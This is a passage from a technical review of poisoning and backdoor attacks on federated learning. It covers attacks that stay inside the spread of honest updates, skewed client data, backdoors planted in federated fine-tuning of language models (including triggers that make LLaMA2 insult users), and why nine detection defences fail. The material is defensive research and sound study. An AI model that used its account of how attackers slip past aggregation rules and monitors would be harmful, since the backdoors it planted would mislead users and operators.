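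Perhaps the two are attackers inventing their data. The honest optimum is then 0. Or perhaps the two are honest clients with unusual data, and two of the other seven are attackers. The honest group then consists of two clients at 1 and five at 0, and if all the losses curve equally, its optimum is 2/7. The server receives the same messages either way, so it must produce the same model, and that model is at least 1/7 away from the optimum in one of the two situations. The argument needs four premises:

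- The server knows nothing about the honest clients' data except what the clients send.
- It knows how many clients may be malicious, but not which ones.
- Honest clients may differ as much as the two groups do here.
- A malicious client can send, in every round, exactly what an honest client with different data would send.

This example also gives the smallest possible $\kappa$. If the seven clients at 0 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly and the rule has to return 0. If the honest clients are instead the two at 1 and five of those at 0, their mean is 2/7, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 4/49. Their variance is 10/49, so $\kappa$ must be at least (4/49)/(10/49) = 0.4.

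Allouah and colleagues got a breakdown point below one half by making the middle group's losses flatter. Suppose the five clients who are honest in both situations have losses that curve a tenth as much as the others'. If the two at 1 are honest too, the optimum moves from 2/7 to 0.8, because flatter losses have less influence on it. Two of the nine clients now largely determine the optimum, and the server still cannot tell whether they are honest. Beyond the breakdown point, the optima of the two situations can be arbitrarily far apart without violating the dissimilarity condition.

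When half the clients are malicious, no averaging rule can guarantee an answer close to the honest clients' value, even if those clients all agree. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows this with two equal groups, one whose data point to −1 and one whose data point to +1. Either group could be the honest one, and no answer is close to both. When fewer than half are malicious, honest clients who agreed perfectly could be identified as the majority, so the attacker relies on their disagreement.

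This argument assumes that the server has no other source of information, which is no longer true if it has a trusted dataset. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server keeps a small clean dataset, 100 examples by default, to compare updates against. In the main setting, those examples have the same distribution as the clients' data overall. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also states that honest data must be in the majority unless a clean dataset or prior statistical knowledge is available. But if the trusted dataset has no examples of the unusual data at the two clients, the server still has to guess.

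Tracking each client's updates over time might undermine the assumption that an attacker can imitate an honest client in every round. If someone hijacks a phone halfway through training, the server may notice that its updates have changed. But an attacker who has imitated the same unusual client since the first round shows no such change, so the lower bound holds for any length of training. Gaucher and colleagues found that when clients send exact gradients and attackers are few enough, a server that treats every round separately already gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. In that case, tracking clients over time can reduce the worst-case error by at most that factor.

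Clients usually compute gradients on small batches, so their updates also differ by chance. Momentum, a running average of a client's past gradients, reduces this random noise. Ruan and colleagues tested whether it also helps with uneven data, using handwritten digits with 17 honest clients and no attack. When the data were nearly even but each batch held a single image, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When batches were large but the data followed an uneven Dir(0.1) split, momentum barely narrowed the gap.

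### Attacks inside the honest spread

Many stronger attacks use the same basic method as the attackers who sent −2 in the opening example. In the "a little is enough" attack, malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and send the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. The more the honest updates vary, the larger this shift can be. If two attackers among nine clients send the mean minus one standard deviation, they move the plain average by 0.017 in the tightly grouped case and by 0.44 in the scattered one. Small shifts add up when attackers repeat them in the same direction every round. A stricter filter doesn't solve the problem, because a filter that rejects the attackers' −2 also rejects an honest client's −2.

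Karimireddy and colleagues designed a simpler attack, called mimic, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. No filter can separate the copies from the original, and each copy is a good update on its own. Together they give one client's data too much influence. The table shows test accuracy in percent on handwritten digits. In the uneven splits, the researchers sorted the images by digit before dividing them among clients. The runs without an attack used 20 clients and a dataset with some digits much rarer than others. The mimic runs used balanced digits and 25 clients, five of them malicious.

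| Rule | No attack, even | No attack, uneven | Mimic, even | Mimic, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Three of the four robust rules lost accuracy on uneven data with no attacker present. Scores below 90% meant that the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. The paper explains this with an example in which about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1, because they are designed to return a typical update and no update is typical of this group. In the Mimic attack, the attackers all copy one client, which consistently pushes the choice towards that client. Mimic barely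 affected plain averaging, because five copies among 25 updates can shift an average only by a limited amount, although an attacker who sent enormous values would still ruin it. Averaging updates in small random groups first reduces the differences among honest updates, but *Fixing by Mixing* showed that this can multiply the attackers' share by the group size.

Sorting by digit is an extreme split, but a Dirichlet split can cause similar trouble. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across the attacks tested on CIFAR-10 with Dir(0.1). The paper's own defence compares updates with the directions that training has taken so far. It had no consistent advantage over simpler rules against flipped labels or updates designed to stay within the variation among honest clients.

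Karimireddy and colleagues assume that attackers know what every other client sends. An attacker who sees only the data on its own clients has to estimate the honest mean and spread, and uneven data make that estimate less reliable. The extra room that heterogeneity gives an attacker with full knowledge is therefore an upper limit on what a real attacker gains.

### Client sampling and local training

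Most of these proofs assume that every client takes part in every round and takes a single training step, whereas federated averaging uses only some of the clients in each round and has them take several steps. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) works out what changes under those conditions.

When the server samples clients, the attackers' share varies from round to round, and a single round with a malicious majority can ruin the model. In the extreme case, if 10% of clients are malicious and the server picks one client per round, the chance of 50 rounds without an attacker is about 0.5%. A more realistic case had 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, and 500 rounds. For 99% confidence, the server picked 26 clients per round and allowed for 11 malicious ones, although the average round would contain 2.6. The smallest possible $\kappa$ is 0.125 when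 all 150 clients take part and 2.75 when the server allows for 11 attackers among 26 clients. Sampling doesn't push honest updates further apart, but the same disagreement can then cause 22 times as much squared error in the worst round. In a test on FEMNIST with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training failed when the server picked fewer than 30 clients per round.

Local training steps do add to the spread, because they increase drift. With a fixed step size, the drift term in the error bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, $K$. The researchers avoid this by shrinking the step size in proportion to $1/K$, after which the drift term fades as training goes on. What remains of the error caused by attackers is of the order

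$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + G^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to small batches. More local steps average out the noise, but the term due to uneven data stays. In experiments with 5 to 35 local steps, more steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. So local training can help or hurt a robust rule depending on the step size, and it cannot take the error below the floor that $G^2$ sets.

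### How disagreement changes during training

The constants $G$ and $B$ have to cover every possible model, including ones that training never visits. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead calculated the disagreement along the path that training takes. In their linear regression problem, each honest client has its own true parameters and draws $\tau$ fresh samples per round. The average disagreement over training is at most a constant times the sum of three parts:

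- The average squared distance between the honest clients' true parameters. This part is permanent.
- The average squared gradient of the honest loss, multiplied by a factor of order $1/\tau$. This shrinks as the model improves.
- An error due to noisy labels, also of order $1/\tau$.

The factor in the second part replaces $B^2$. Enough data per client makes this factor small, so the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ becomes a minimum sample size. This result is consistent with the breakdown point $1/(2+B^2)$ because the breakdown point covers every problem that satisfies the dissimilarity condition, while the new result covers only regression with well-behaved inputs. For arbitrary data, extra samples may not help. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a lower bound for private training that does not depend on the number of samples per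 client, because each client might hold many copies of a single point.

The permanent part comes from differences between clients in $P(y \mid x)$, the rule linking inputs to outputs. Most experiments on skew leave these differences out. If all honest clients share one rule, the permanent part is zero. Similarly, Karimireddy and colleagues had shown that training can reach the true optimum when the model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because honest gradients then all approach zero and attackers stand out more and more. But their proof requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. With $c = 1$ and 10% of clients malicious ($\delta = 0.1$), $B^2$ would have to be below 0.17, so the result covers only mild disagreement.

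Another way to remove the permanent part is to let clients' models differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) lets each client keep its own output layer and share only the layers beneath it. In their analysis, disagreement over the shared layers shrinks with training and with more data, and differences between clients leave no lasting term. Neither of Toso and colleagues' two analyses yet covers clients that take part only in some rounds.

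### Optimisation error and backdoors

All of these bounds concern $L_H$, the average loss on honest clients' data, so they are directly relevant to untargeted poisoning, where the attacker tries to raise this loss. They weight every honest client equally, regardless of dataset size, and assume attackers can send any vector. Different limits apply to attackers who can only flip labels.

A low optimisation error doesn't rule out a backdoor. If no honest client has an image with the attacker's square in the corner, two models can have exactly the same honest loss even though one labels every such image correctly and the other always gives the attacker's label. A semantic backdoor does raise the honest loss, but only slightly. If one honest image in 1,000 shows a purple car, a model that gets every purple car wrong loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A high error floor doesn't imply a successful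 backdoor either, since the error may be unrelated to the attacker's chosen inputs. Karimireddy and colleagues restrict their claims to overall accuracy and describe backdoors under uneven data as an open problem, so only experiments can show how label skew affects backdoor success.

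## Whether uneven data helps or hinders the attacker

Researchers have argued both that uneven data weakens attacks and that it strengthens them. On the first view, a client whose data comes mostly from a few classes learns those classes very strongly, and its update outweighs a backdoor. On the second, honest updates that point in different directions partly cancel, so malicious updates that agree with one another have more influence. For example, the average of ten honest updates of length 1 has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only 0.32 if they are at right angles to one another.

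Malicious updates can cancel each other out in the same way if the attackers hold different data. The effect of label skew may therefore depend on whose data are skewed, but the first systematic study of the question skewed all clients' data at once.

### *Curse or Redemption?*

Zawad and colleagues planted backdoors in models trained on three datasets, while varying the maximum number of classes per client.

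| Dataset | Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| Sent140 | Positive or negative tweets | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 200 | 20 | 500 |

Half the clients in each round were malicious, and half the samples in each of their batches carried the trigger. At each level of skew, the researchers ran the attack ten times, varying the class mix on the malicious clients. As skew rose, median attack success fell and the ten runs varied more. Gaussian and Dirichlet sampling gave consistent results. The tweet dataset is of little use for judging a trend, though, because it has only two classes and its Heterogeneity Index can therefore only be 0 or 1.

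The widening spread suggested that the attackers' own data mattered. To check, the researchers held the skew fixed and tried 25 class mixes on the malicious clients. Attack success varied greatly between mixes. They then varied the number of attackers and the total amount of poisoned data. Both mattered less than the class mix, and neither had a clear effect, although earlier work had assumed that more of either makes an attack stronger.

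What made a mix effective was its similarity to the training data as a whole. Zawad and colleagues measured this with the chi-squared distance

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $E_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the training data and $O_i$ is its frequency in the attackers' data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. Attackers whose data cover eight of them evenly are at a distance of 0.25, attackers with five are at 1, and attackers with two are at 4. Attack success tended to rise as the distance fell, and it also became more predictable. Some attacks with a small distance beat attacks that used more poisoned data at a larger one.

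The timing of the poisoned samples within a client's local training also had a large effect, and skew weakened the attack much less when the attacker chose that timing well. The researchers also compared each client's final-layer weights with those of the previous global model, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. At high skew, honest clients' similarities dropped until they overlapped with those of malicious clients, so a defence that flags unusual directions would have difficulty separating the two.

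### Three proposed remedies

In the first remedy, the server retrains each client's model on a small, evenly mixed dataset before averaging. Attack success fell from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST and from 100% to 36% on Sent140. But the server's dataset was a tenth the size of the whole training set, which is more than most federated systems could collect. The method also needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

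The second is to make each client wait a minimum number of rounds before the server can pick it again, so that the backdoor has time to fade from the model. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Dataset | 10-round wait | 20-round wait | 50-round wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 87 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83 | 23 | 11 |
| Sent140 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

A 10-round wait had almost no effect, while a 20-round wait gave nearly all of the benefit. The number of clients may partly explain this. With 200 clients and 20 per round, each client takes part once every ten rounds on average, so a 10-round wait barely changes how often anyone takes part. A 20-round wait would leave enough eligible clients for only ten per round on average, so either the rounds were smaller or the population was larger than in the main experiments. On Sent140, where training lasted only ten rounds, a client with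 a 20-round wait could take part just once. The benefit may therefore come from each attacker contributing less often, as well as from forgetting.

The third remedy is to mislead attackers about the overall class mix. When the false mix was at a chi-squared distance of 0.9 from the true one, attack success fell from 91% to 24% on FEMNIST and from 84% to 18% on CIFAR-10. This remedy assumes that attackers rely on the false mix, but attackers who control half the clients, as in these tests, could estimate the true mix from their own data.

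### Whether overfitting drowns the backdoor

Zawad and colleagues attribute the fall in attack success to overfitting. A client whose data covers few classes learns features specific to that data, and these may become so pronounced that the backdoor is noise by comparison. If overfitting by honest clients is the cause, making only their data more uneven should weaken an attack.

Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu ran this test later in 2021, in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*. They trained models with ten clients, one of them malicious. The attacker always had 1,000 samples drawn evenly from the training data, regardless of how the data was split among the other clients. It added a small plus sign to its images and gave them all the same label. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

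| Split | Fashion-MNIST, main accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, main accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1.0) | 89.9 | 64.3 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| Dir(0.5) | 89.6 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 90.4 |
| Dir(0.25) | 88.5 | 77.3 | 71.8 | 91.5 |

Attack success rose with skew on both datasets, the opposite of what the overfitting explanation predicts. The rise on CIFAR-10 was small, probably because the attack already worked nine times out of ten. On Fashion-MNIST, attack success rose by 13 percentage points while main accuracy fell by just over one point, so an operator watching only main accuracy would hardly have noticed a change.

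The attackers' own data better explain the fall that Zawad and colleagues found. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) measured the angles between updates on FEMNIST. When attackers simply trained on poisoned local data, their updates scattered about as much as honest ones did, and the angles grew as the data became more uneven. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that two attacks designed to make backdoors last depended heavily on whether the malicious clients all trained on the same dataset. When they had different data, their updates pulled the model in different directions and it lost the backdoor more easily.

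This does not rule out overfitting. Dir(0.25) with ten clients is a much milder skew than one class per client, and overfitting by honest clients may matter more at that extreme. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu also had one attacker among ten clients, whereas Zawad and colleagues had as many attackers as honest clients in every round. A decisive test would repeat the 2021 design and skew only one side's data at a time.

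Zawad and colleagues' results on skew are also weak evidence about sparser or simpler attacks, because attackers made up half of every round and used a distributed attack, in which each malicious client plants one part of the trigger. Such attacks depend on many attackers taking part together. When Dao and colleagues made 10% of clients malicious and let the server pick clients at random, the distributed attack succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for an ordinary fixed trigger.

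### Untargeted poisoning of medical images

In *Towards Robust Federated Learning*, Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues (2025) studied a poisoning attack that aims to lower overall accuracy, and concluded that skew makes it more harmful. They trained a classifier on BloodMNIST, a set of small images of eight types of blood cell. The server picked five of 50 clients per round for 100 rounds and used no defence. Thirty percent of the clients were malicious and flipped the labels of 80% of their samples. The splits ranged from Dir(0.9) to Dir(0.1) and from seven classes per client to two. The researchers report the sharpest falls in accuracy at Dir(0.1).

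But part of that fall would have happened without an attack. If a clean model falls from 90% to 60% as skew rises and a poisoned one falls from 80% to 50%, the attack lowers accuracy by ten points in both cases. Soubih and colleagues plot clean and poisoned accuracy at each level of skew and describe the harms from skew and poisoning as compounding, but they report no figures for the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy. The results are also noisy because each round includes only five clients. With 15 malicious clients among 50, about 15% of rounds have a malicious majority and another 15% have no attackers at all.

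There is still good reason to expect label skew to make label-flipping attacks somewhat worse. Honest clients that hold the affected class correct the damage, because their labels contradict the flipped ones on the same kind of image, and label skew leaves fewer of these clients in each round. If each client holds two of the eight classes, the chance that a round of five includes no honest client with a given class is about 38%. It would be 24% without attackers, and only about 0.1% with attackers if every client had every class. Skew alone therefore accounts for most of the 38%, but the attack adds noticeably to it.

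Honest clients have no images with an artificial trigger, so their training can only dilute the backdoor or gradually overwrite it. This difference from label flipping may explain why label skew seems to help attackers who flip labels, while the results for backdoors are mixed.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether the number of attackers matters. Soubih and colleagues found that the share of malicious clients mattered more than the share of poisoned samples on each, whereas Zawad and colleagues found no clear effect of either. But Zawad and colleagues kept the total amount of poisoned data constant when they added attackers. In the medical study, each extra attacker added more poisoned data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of attackers from that of the total amount of poisoned data.

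FedNova, which adjusts each client's contribution for the amount of local training it does, kept more accuracy than FedAvg under attack. It also did better on clean uneven data, so its advantage under attack may come from handling skew well rather than from resisting poisoning.

### Damage measured client by client

All of these results are averages over a test set or over clients. Lai and colleagues instead measured attack success separately for each client, using that client's own test data and local version of the model. They used far more clients than Zawad and colleagues, with 3,400 on FEMNIST and 5,600 on a set of tweets, and made between 0.1% and 1% of them malicious.

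Skew hardly changed the attacks' average success. On the tweets, the success of two established backdoor attacks varied only modestly between Dir(0.01) and Dir(100). Lai and colleagues also built a coordinated attack, whose malicious updates stay consistent with each other even when the attackers' data differ. Its average success was 83.3% at Dir(0.01), 80.0% at Dir(1) and 79.9% at Dir(100). This supports the claim that skew helps a coordinated attacker, but a change of 3.4 points is small when $\alpha$ varies by a factor of 10,000. With MetaFed, a method that gives each client a personalised model, success rose slightly as the data became more even.

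The differences between clients were much larger. The table groups FEMNIST's honest clients by how badly the coordinated attack affected them. Similarity measures how closely a client's class mix matches that of the attackers' combined data.

| Honest clients | Average attack success | Similarity to the attackers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected 1% | 98.5% | 0.95 |
| Next 24% | 67.1% | 0.91 |
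| Next 25% | 58.2% | 0.90 |
| Remaining half | 31.6% | 0.85 |

The attack's average success rate over all these clients is about 47%, but almost none of them have a rate near that. It almost always succeeds against some clients and fails two times in three against half of them. Averages also understate the danger from small numbers of attackers. When 0.5% of clients were malicious, the overall figures fell, but success among the most affected quarter of clients still averaged 86%.

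The researchers formed the groups partly by attack success, so the first column of figures had to fall from top to bottom. The evidence about data is in the second column, which shows that clients whose class mix resembled the attackers' were more vulnerable. Lai and colleagues attribute this to closer agreement between these clients' updates and the malicious ones.

However, the similarity measure is crude because it uses the cosine similarity of cumulative class counts, which depends on the order of the classes. In a ten-class task, a client that holds only the first class scores 0.89 against an even mix, and a client that holds only the last scores 0.51, although both are equally unbalanced. The pattern on the tweets was similar, which makes the result more credible, but a measure that ignored class order would be a better test.

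### Federated language models

In experiments on language models, clients usually fine-tune a trained model and often send updates for only a small set of added parameters. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat with ten clients, four of them malicious. Their backdoors made the model insult the user when a prompt contained a trigger. They grouped the training texts into five categories by length and divided each category among the clients with a Dirichlet split. This is closer to feature skew than to label skew, since the clients differed in the length of their texts. The table gives attack success in percent under plain averaging.

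| Trigger | Dir(0.1) | Dir(0.5) | Dir(10) | Dir(100) | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 64 | 72 | 75 | 74 | 76 |
| Three words together | 86 | 84 | 85 | 88 | 82 |
| Any one of three words | 6 | 29 | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| A stated year | 41 | 39 | 42 | 55 | 42 |
| A topic phrase | 82 | 85 | 80 | 91 | 81 |
| Average | 56 | 62 | 68 | 73 | 66 |

The paper's table shows that attacks on plain averaging succeeded less often with uneven data, with average success about ten points lower at Dir(0.1) than on the even split. The paper's text concludes the opposite, that uneven data made plain averaging more vulnerable. The drop is not good evidence that skew protects language models, because one attack accounts for nearly nine of the ten points. That attack divides its poisoned examples among three alternative trigger words, which may leave too few examples of each when the data are uneven.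 The other four attacks average 68% success at Dir(0.1) and 70% on the even split. Each figure comes from about 100 test prompts, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

The model trained with plain averaging also did badly in a separate test of ordinary performance, with a perplexity of about 256,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so guessing at random from LLaMA 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give a perplexity of about 32,000. Because the model did worse than random guessing on ordinary text, it is a poor guide to how a usable model would respond to an attack.

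Poisoned data can also be spread unevenly when no client is malicious. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied clients who unknowingly download poisoned examples from public sources. They fine-tuned two models of about seven billion parameters to answer questions, again with ten clients. When 2% of the data on every client was poisoned, the attack success rate was above 70%. With the poisoning rate held at 10%, the success rate was below 1% when one of the ten clients had poisoned data and above 60% when four did.

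Krum and the detection defence FreqFed kept attack success near zero when fewer than half the clients were affected. Both failed beyond that point because they rely on a clean majority. In the main experiments, all clients drew their clean data from the same distribution, so these results show the effect of spreading poisoned data across clients but not the effect of label skew.

There is less evidence on untargeted attacks. *FedLNS* (2026) reports that raising the share of malicious clients from zero to 40% increased perplexity by 28% under plain averaging and by 17% under a version of Krum that averages several updates. That test also used evenly mixed data, so it is still unclear whether label skew helps or hinders either kind of attack on language models.

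### How much a defence changes the result

Once the server uses a defence, skew helps the attacker more consistently. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) found that average attack success against defended models on CIFAR-10 was 16.9 points higher at Dir(0.1) than at Dir(5.0). Success also varied more at Dir(0.1), with a standard deviation of 17.3 points, compared with 2.9 to 7.8 at $\alpha$ of 0.4 and above. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that attack success against FLAME, a defence that clusters updates by direction, was 14.7% at Dir(0.2) and 9.3% at Dir(0.7). The corresponding rates against FLTrust were 10.4% and 7.2%. *FedBAP* (2025) found that most of the defences it tested also became less effective against a simple fixed trigger as skew increased.

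This is probably because malicious updates are harder to detect when honest updates differ more from one another. A defence may also discard honest clients whose updates would have diluted the backdoor. Neither effect occurs under plain averaging.

The pattern has exceptions. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu repeated their experiment with a defence called robust learning rate, which reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. On Fashion-MNIST, attack success stayed below 4% at every level of skew. On CIFAR-10, it was 20% at Dir(1.0), 13% at Dir(0.5) and 30% at Dir(0.25), where the standard deviation across five runs was 21 points. Main accuracy fell from 74% to 57% over the same range. So at high skew the defence reduced accuracy more and protected less reliably.

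Very strong attacks can also hide any effect of skew, because their success rate has little room to rise. In *Venomancer* (2024), undefended models gave the attacker's label at least 92% of the time at every level of skew tested. More uneven data raised attack success by about six percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and lowered it by less than one on CIFAR-10. In *BadPromptFL* (2025), which covers models that combine images and text, attack success also stayed high from Dir(0.1) to Dir(0.9).

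### Where the disagreement comes from

Zawad and colleagues found that skew weakened backdoors, while Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu found that it strengthened them. The two designs differ most clearly in the attackers' data and in the share of clients that were malicious, and the chi-squared results favour the attackers' data as the main cause of the disagreement. A defence cannot explain the disagreement, since neither main experiment had one, and nor can the attack's goal, since both attacks were backdoors. Averaging over clients is also an unlikely cause, because both studies tested the global model on pooled data.

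On that reading, both original claims can be true. Skewed data makes honest clients less able to resist an attack together, but it also weakens the attack if the malicious clients' own data is skewed and they don't coordinate. An attacker who hijacks a few random phones gets only the data on them, so skew may hinder the attack. An attacker who can choose the training data, or pool the data from the hijacked clients, avoids most of this problem. Experiments that give skewed data to both honest and malicious clients therefore probably underestimate the threat from a well-prepared attacker.

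The attack's goal matters more for the medical results, where honest clients' labels directly contradict the attacker's. Averaging affects how large the harm appears more than its direction. Even when the average doesn't change, the backdoor can work nearly every time for one group of clients, who may be the ones the attacker most wants to reach.

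## Nine detection defences tested under label, feature and quantity skew

Ye and colleagues tested whether uneven data make malicious clients harder to detect. They divided the data among clients in different ways, ran nine published detection defences against the same backdoor attack, and recorded how many malicious clients each defence caught.

### How the defences tell clients apart

Ye and colleagues break detection into three steps. The server first measures some property of each client's update. It then compares the measurements in a way that should widen the gap between honest and malicious clients. Finally, it applies a rule to choose which clients to drop.

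| Defence | What it measures | How it widens the gap | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | All parameters | Lists each client's distances to all others | Keeps the largest cluster |
| FreqFed | Frequencies in the update | Lists each client's distances to all others | Keeps the largest cluster |
| Multi-metrics | All parameters, with several distance measures | Adds up each client's distances to all others | Selects a fixed number of clients by score |
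| FLTrust | All parameters | Compares the update with one trained on the server's clean data | Applies a threshold |
| FL-Defender | The last layer | Compares each client's distances with the median client's | Suspects clients far from the median |
| FoolsGold | The last layer | Finds the most similar other client | Suspects clients with a near-twin |
| FLDetector | Consistency between successive updates | Averages over recent rounds | Separates clients into clusters |
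| CrowdGuard | Activity in every hidden layer, on other clients' data | Compares the client's model with the global model | Clusters the results |
| FLShield | Error on each class, on other clients' data | Compares the client's model with the previous global model | Suspects clients with low scores |

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) measures the angle between every pair of updates and groups the updates with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and treats points that fit none of them as outliers. HDBSCAN does not need a fixed number of clusters. With a fixed number, an attacker could plant as many different backdoors as there were clusters, and at least one would probably end up in the same cluster as the honest updates. After filtering, FLAME shortens unusually long updates and adds random noise to the average. Its designers wanted a defence that worked however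 the data were distributed.

FreqFed clusters in the same way, but first applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the list of parameters as a sum of slow and fast oscillations. The idea is that a backdoor shifts the update towards particular frequencies.

*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang and Li, 2023) argues that straight-line distance becomes meaningless when a model has so many parameters, and that no single distance catches every kind of malicious update. Multi-metrics therefore combines several distances and adjusts their weights. Huang and Li report that it adapts well to a wide range of uneven data splits, but Ye and colleagues found that it usually failed. One reason Ye and colleagues suggest is that it adds up each client's distances, which loses information.

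In a small example with a single distance measure, three of eight clients are malicious and send identical updates, each 0.8 away from every honest update. If the honest clients have similar data and their updates are 0.1 apart, an honest client's distances add up to 2.8 and a malicious client's to 4.0, so the attackers stand out. If uneven data push the honest updates 0.5 apart, the honest total rises to 4.4 while the malicious total stays at 4.0, so the attackers look more normal than the honest clients. A defence could still identify the attackers from their full lists of distances, because each list contains two zeros.

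FLDetector uses a client's past behaviour. When the global model changes from $G_{t-1}$ to $G_t$, an honest client's update should change in a predictable way:

$$W_i^t = W_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(G_t - G_{t-1})$$

Here $W_i^t$ is client $i$'s update in round $t$, and $H_i^t$ describes the curvature of that client's loss. The server cannot calculate $H_i^t$ for each client, so it estimates one value for all clients from the history of the global model. Suppose a model's only parameter moves by 0.1. If every honest client has a curvature of 2, the server correctly predicts that each of their updates will change by 0.2. If half have a curvature of 1 and half have a curvature of 3, their updates change by 0.1 and 0.3, so the same prediction is wrong for all of them.

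### The experimental design

The experiments used five image datasets and the LOAN table of loan applications. By default, 30 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server selected 25 clients per round. Each malicious client poisoned 20% of its data, and the server gave all selected clients equal weight. The attack was the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger among the malicious clients.

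The researchers split four of the image datasets evenly and in six uneven ways: two classes per client, three classes per client, Dir(0.1), Dir(0.5), Gau(0.1) noise and qDir(0.5) dataset sizes. For FEMNIST and LOAN, they used the natural groupings instead.

Ye and colleagues count a defence as successful if attack success falls below 20% and main-task accuracy drops by no more than three points compared with plain averaging. This standard is generous, since a backdoor that works on 19% of triggered inputs would still worry most operators. The 20% threshold hardly affects the main results, because attack success is above 90% in most of the failures they describe.

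Attack success depends on more than detection. For instance, FLAME's added noise can weaken a backdoor that its filter has missed. The researchers therefore also report how many malicious and honest clients each defence classified correctly on CIFAR-10. They judge FLDetector only by its true positive rate, because it needs several rounds of history before it can act, and by then the backdoor is already in the model and fades slowly.

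### Label skew

The table summarises the outcomes described in the defence-by-defence analysis, which concentrates on CIFAR-10. Percentages are attack success rates with the defence running.

| Defence | Label skew | Noise, Gau(0.1) | Quantity skew, qDir(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Fails at Dir(0.1): 91.87% | Works | Weakened |
| FreqFed | Fails at Dir(0.1): 93.45% | Works | Weakened |
| FLDetector | Fails at Dir(0.1): 96.3% | Works | Works |
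| FLShield | Fails at Dir(0.1) and two classes: over 93% | Works | Works |
| FoolsGold | Fails: over 92% | Works | Works |
| CrowdGuard | Fails: over 90% | Works | Fails: over 90% |
| FL-Defender | Fails: over 95% | Fails | Fails |
| FLTrust | Fails: over 92% | Fails | Fails |
| Multi-metrics | Usually fails: over 90% | Usually fails | Usually fails |

Label skew did the most damage, and Dir(0.1) defeated even the four defences that had coped with milder splits.

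FLAME drops every client that does not fit the largest cluster. It therefore still removed the attackers at Dir(0.5) and with three classes per client, even though the honest updates no longer formed a tight cluster. This stopped working only at Dir(0.1), where honest and malicious updates overlapped too much. The same rule also drops honest clients with unusual data. *FedSurrogate* (2026) lists frequent misclassification of honest clients as FLAME's main weakness on uneven data, along with the accuracy lost to its noise.

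FL-Defender and FoolsGold examine only the last layer, where a backdoor shows most clearly because the attacker has changed the labels. A client's mix of classes also affects this layer. A client with no pictures of cats trains its last layer to make "cat" less likely for every input, and a client with only pictures of cats does the reverse. Under label skew, last-layer updates therefore differ more among honest clients, and also among malicious ones. FoolsGold fails in this setting because it identifies malicious clients by their similarity to one another.

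FLTrust caught only about 45% to 55% of malicious clients under uneven data. It tends to reject honest clients whose data differ from the server's clean dataset. An earlier study, *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023), describes a run in which FLTrust filtered out honest models while accepting malicious ones at reduced weight. The backdoor worked 74.71% of the time in one of the study's scenarios, but FLTrust weakened it in most of the others.

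CrowdGuard and FLShield test how each client's model behaves on data held by other clients. An honest client's model trained mostly on ships tends to over-predict "ship", much as a backdoored model over-predicts the attacker's label. It also makes large errors on classes that were rare in its training data, which lowers its FLShield score to the level of a malicious client's. FLShield uses only the model's final output and did better than CrowdGuard, which uses all the layers. Ye and colleagues think this is because early layers detect generic features such as edges, which look much the same with or without a backdoor.

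### Noise and unequal dataset sizes

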